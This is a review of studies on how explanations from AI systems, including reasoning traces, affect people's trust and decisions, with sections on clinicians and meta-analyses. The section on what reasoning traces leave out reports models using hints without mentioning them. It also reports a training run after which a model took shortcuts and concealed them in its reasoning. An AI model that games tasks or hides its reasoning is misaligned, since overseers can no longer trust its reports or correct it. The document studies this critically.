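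This shows that people can use honest information about an answer's weaknesses, but the test was easy. The warnings were almost instructions about which answer to prefer, and workers had just answered the same question without them. Six of the 21 workers also made 180 of the 300 comparisons. An answer from a model's memory may be correct, so some of the people who preferred it may not have been wrong. Workers tended to dismiss sources for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

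Companies may unintentionally train models to produce these features. They often fine-tune models on people's ratings of responses, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. A model trained on such ratings will tend to write whatever people find satisfying. Palod and colleagues suspect that this is why one-sided explanations were so persuasive, but they did not test it.

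### What a reasoning trace can leave out

Careful readers can find a contradiction or a missing step in a reasoning trace, but a trace can also be a complete and valid argument that omits what led the model to its answer. For example, a model might find the answer to an exam problem in a file it was not meant to use, then write out a standard derivation. Every line of the derivation may be correct, in which case even a careful reader could not tell from the text where the answer came from.

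In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper that Palod and colleagues cite, Chen and others showed that models do leave out such influences. When given questions with hints about the answers, the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Training can make these omissions more common. Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

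Someone comparing traces from before and after this training would have seen far fewer admissions in the later ones and could easily have concluded that the model had become more honest, although the explanations looked better because they were less complete. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result is about the model's behaviour, and no one tested whether users trusted the later traces more.

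Most users don't see the full reasoning trace. The large American developers show what appears to be a summary, which might omit a sentence revealing that the model took a shortcut. Palod and colleagues also cite research in which models reached correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader, and in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Checking a trace line by line therefore tests only the argument written there. This can be worthwhile, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer or whether it will reason well next time.

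### When people notice

People are better at noticing flaws that are visible in the explanation itself. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants became suspicious when statements in an explanation contradicted one another, and some asked for sources to check what they had read. The researchers then examined both contradictions and sources in their experiment with Theta.

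Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which the models had produced themselves. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. A visibly flawed explanation was thus safer than none, because it made people warier of the answer. However, three explanations are a small sample, and they may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

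Clickable sources also helped people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers by more. Unlike progressive disclosure, which gives readers more of the system's own account, a source lets them compare that account with something else. The benefit depends on whether the sources are relevant and whether people open them. Kim and her co-authors mention an earlier study in which people rarely opened sources.

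*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with the knowledge and motive to examine explanations. The researchers ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems. In part of each game, teams first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and chose a final answer.

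The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. A randomly chosen AI answer would have been right 59% of the time, so the teams did much more than copy the AI. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with better decisions. Teams that had started with a wrong answer abandoned it 12% more often when they saw such explanations. Players had just heard the clues, so they could check whether an answer matched them. Most participants in the exam experiment had no comparable way to check the answers.

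The researchers also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an AI answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. Right answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, the use of evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both. So even experts relied partly on appearances, and an explanation with an irrelevant quotation might have persuaded them.

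These are correlations from a small group of enthusiasts. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and a system that cites the right clue may also give better answers or face easier questions. When teams revised an answer, an observer who studied the recordings attributed 55% of the decisions to agreement between the AI systems, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4% to the explanations.

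Agreement could also mislead the players. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. In one match, however, a system called Magicarp agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while the other system gave a different answer at 80%. After reading both explanations, the players trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the question itself, and they switched to that system's correct answer.

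## What reviews of many studies show about explanation and trust

Many experiments on explanations and trust are too small to settle much individually, and their results often conflict. Researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically, or a systematic review, which gathers every study that meets set criteria and compares the findings. These methods can show whether explanations usually raise trust, but they are less able to show whether good explanations raise it more than poor ones, because few of the original studies assessed the quality of their explanations.

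### The average link between explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.194 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. Explainability therefore accounts for under 4% of the variance in trust (0.194² ≈ 0.038).

A correlation of 0.194 is less negligible than it sounds. If half the people in an experiment saw explanations and half did not, it would mean average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher with explanations. About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would then report more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

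The 90 results also varied a great deal. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which estimates the average effect while allowing the true effect to differ from study to study. They report an I² of 78%, which means that an estimated 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, such as different systems, users or explanations, rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how an explanation will affect trust in any particular system.

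The review has other weaknesses. Atf and Lewis call the same correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, and "weak" fits better. They say they excluded qualitative and mixed-methods studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they report including 30 studies that measured trust qualitatively. It is unclear how they got correlations from these studies, and readers can't check because the review doesn't list the 90 studies it covers.

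More importantly, Atf and Lewis did not grade the quality of the explanations. In their analysis, an empty explanation that raises trust counts in favour of explainability, while a sound explanation that lowers trust in a bad classifier, as in the husky experiment, counts against it. Even explanations that always raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones could produce an average correlation of zero. We therefore can't tell from the result whether sound explanations lead to more trust than unsound ones, whether too much detail reduces trust, or whether any of the trust was warranted.

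### Clinicians' trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust, selected from 778 screened papers. Explanations raised trust in five studies. In two others, they could raise or lower it depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. Two studies found no effect, and one reached no conclusion.

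The reviewers conclude that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones can undermine it. Much of the evidence on complexity comes from two studies by the same team. In one, doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In the other, 41 medical practitioners more readily accepted recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. Some said they would be reluctant to use the tool because its explanations took so much effort to understand.

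Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that oversimplified explanations could make doctors falsely certain and lead them to trust AI blindly. This is plausible, but none of the ten studies seems to have tested it. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians. The largest was a survey in which 295 physicians were more inclined to trust AI whose results they found explainable, but this may be because people who like a system rate everything about it highly.

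In a newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) cover 51 medical imaging studies with 861 clinicians in total. For each outcome, they counted how many results went in each direction among the studies that measured it directly. "Safety" here means whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

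| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually raised trust, but only six studies tested safety directly, so we don't know whether most of these increases were warranted. In one of the two safety studies with negative results, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

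A count like this can also attribute gains from the AI's predictions to its explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but the heat map added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The count also gives small studies as much weight as large ones. Of the 51 studies, about 65% had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

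Only four of the studies took place in real or nearly real clinical care. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heat maps as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another of the four, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

No study in the review followed clinicians long enough to see whether their trust became better matched to the system. This matters because explanations may affect trust differently later on. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), based on interviews with Australian critical care clinicians, distinguishes initial trust, which depends on how useful a tool seems, from later trust, which depends on how useful it has proved.

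### Studies that varied what clinicians saw

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses from a system that was 81% accurate. The clinicians first worked alone and then saw the system's diagnosis. In later rounds, the system added the probability of each diagnosis, the location of the tumour, and finally its confidence in that location. Ud Din and colleagues report that the added detail made the system harder to understand and lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy compared with the diagnosis alone, but had no significant effect on trust. All the clinicians did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

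A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, found that high confidence scores raised trust but led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. Low scores reduced trust and made clinicians take longer.

Two studies of prostate scans allow a rough comparison between poor and better explanations. In one, ten radiologists saw heat maps that often highlighted the wrong place, and their trust fell. In the other, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, and their trust, understanding and scoring accuracy improved. Both groups were small and the studies differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not be the only cause of the different results.

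*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a dose recommended by AI, and then with both the recommended dose and an explanation. Their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, although the second drop could have been due to chance. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then to 8.5.

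In ten cases, without the clinicians' knowledge, the researchers replaced the explanations with faulty ones that shuffled which factors had which effects on the dose. The benefits of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the junior doctors. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, and they did not measure trust in the system. The study included only four junior doctors, so the comparison with their senior colleagues is unreliable. Still, this is one of the few clinical experiments to vary the quality of explanations while keeping their format the same.

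He and colleagues produced the "good" explanations by adjusting their explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation listed a factor as lowering the recommended dose when doctors thought it should raise it, and the adjusted version reversed the effect. The explanations' overlap with the factors experts considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more accurate. If the dosing model really did treat that factor the wrong way, the adjusted explanation would hide a fault the doctor needed to know about.

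### Why more trust need not mean better decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) People who saw AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw only the predictions by just 0.09. If task scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the AI and its explanations together add about five points, and the explanations account for about one of them.

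Even that small benefit is uncertain. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the benefit fell to 0.07 and could have been due to chance. In the studies with a low risk of bias, it was 0.05. In Atf and Lewis's review, the effect on trust was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which looks several times larger. The comparison is loose because the two analyses cover different studies and designs, but it suggests that explanations change people's attitudes more than they improve their decisions.

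Suppose a doctor and a model each label 100 scans as normal or abnormal. They disagree on 20, of which the model is right on 12 and the doctor on 8. At first, the doctor always keeps her own answer. If explanations make her trust the model more in general, so that she switches to its answer on ten of the 20 at random, she gains six correct answers and loses four on average. If the explanations instead help her see when the model is right, she might switch on ten but gain nine and lose one. Her reliance on the model rises equally in both cases, but her accuracy rises by two percentage points in the first and eight in the second. If the model had been right on only 8 of the 20, switching at random would have lowered her accuracy on average.

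Trust and performance do not always rise together in real studies either. In one experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 223 physicians read X-rays, some with annotations that explained the advice. The annotations made non-radiologists more accurate but had little or no effect on trust. In the breast cancer experiment, high confidence scores raised trust but lowered accuracy. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that adding explanations to a model's predictions did not significantly change clinicians' trust or reliance when they estimated the age of a pregnancy. Their confidence in their own estimates rose, perhaps because they were doing the task for the third time.

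### The case against explanations for users

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and deny that post-hoc explanations of complex models, including language models, guide people who use AI systems but don't build them to the right level of trust. They accept that developers can use the same tools to find faults.

In one experiment, people treated explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one by its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a study of 457 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the clinicians used a biased AI system with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations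 caused the drop.

The other part is conceptual. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and simple enough for users to follow. They also describe a dilemma for methods such as LIME, which explain a model by using a second, simpler one. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would not be a black box and would need no explanation. If the match is incomplete, a third model must explain how the second relates to the first, and so on without end.

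The dilemma is unconvincing because a user who wants to know how far to rely on a simpler model needs a test of how well it matches the original, not another explanation. LIME's fit to the altered copies is one such test, though an imperfect one. The tension between faithfulness and simplicity is real, but it is a matter of degree, and an explanation can be useful without being complete. Given explanations of six words per post, laypeople could tell without further explanation that one newsgroup classifier would do worse than another on new pages.

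As an alternative, Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts verify and certify AI systems by their results. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification would give users good reason to trust a system's accuracy, but a doctor using a certified system that is right 95% of the time still has to decide whether a particular prediction is among the 5% that are wrong. Results can also change with the setting. The paper gives the example of sepsis models that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. A hospital with different routines would need to know that, even if the models had worked well elsewhere.

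### The kind of explanation and the chance to check it

Critics of this position can reply that the failures come from particular kinds of explanation. Most of the imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review used heat maps or similar methods, which often pleased clinicians without improving diagnoses. The two studies with positive safety results used other designs. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, much like the two-sided explanations for exam answers. Both designs give clinicians something to weigh against the AI's answer.

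However, those two studies had only 16 and 10 clinicians. The strongest evidence that counterfactual explanations lead to more trust than LIME comes from an experiment with 118 non-experts. Haag's larger analysis found no significant difference between types of explanation. The average gains over AI alone were 0.11 standard deviations for explanations that show the influence of each feature, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The margins of error for examples and counterfactuals were more than ±0.2, so moderate differences remain possible. Haag also could not account for the soundness of explanations, because most studies did not report it.

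*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of medical studies, reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But the review also found that clinicians often could not tell a system's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, so they may be learning which systems to trust without learning when to trust them.

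Whether users can check an explanation also seems to matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the features of the case. When participants could not see key features, they relied on the AI most of the time, with or without an explanation. The same explanation can therefore have different effects depending on what else users can see, although greater reliance is not always better.

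Being able to check an AI's claims helps little if people don't do it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could consult both the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If trust makes people check less, a persuasive explanation may make them less likely to look at the evidence that would expose its mistakes.

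Afroogh and colleagues' remedy for misplaced trust is similar to this reply. They recommend safeguards that make users stop and verify, for instance by asking why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. An explanation could be part of such a safeguard if it told users what to check. So the disagreement is mainly about explanations that people read passively, the kind most of the reviewed studies tested.
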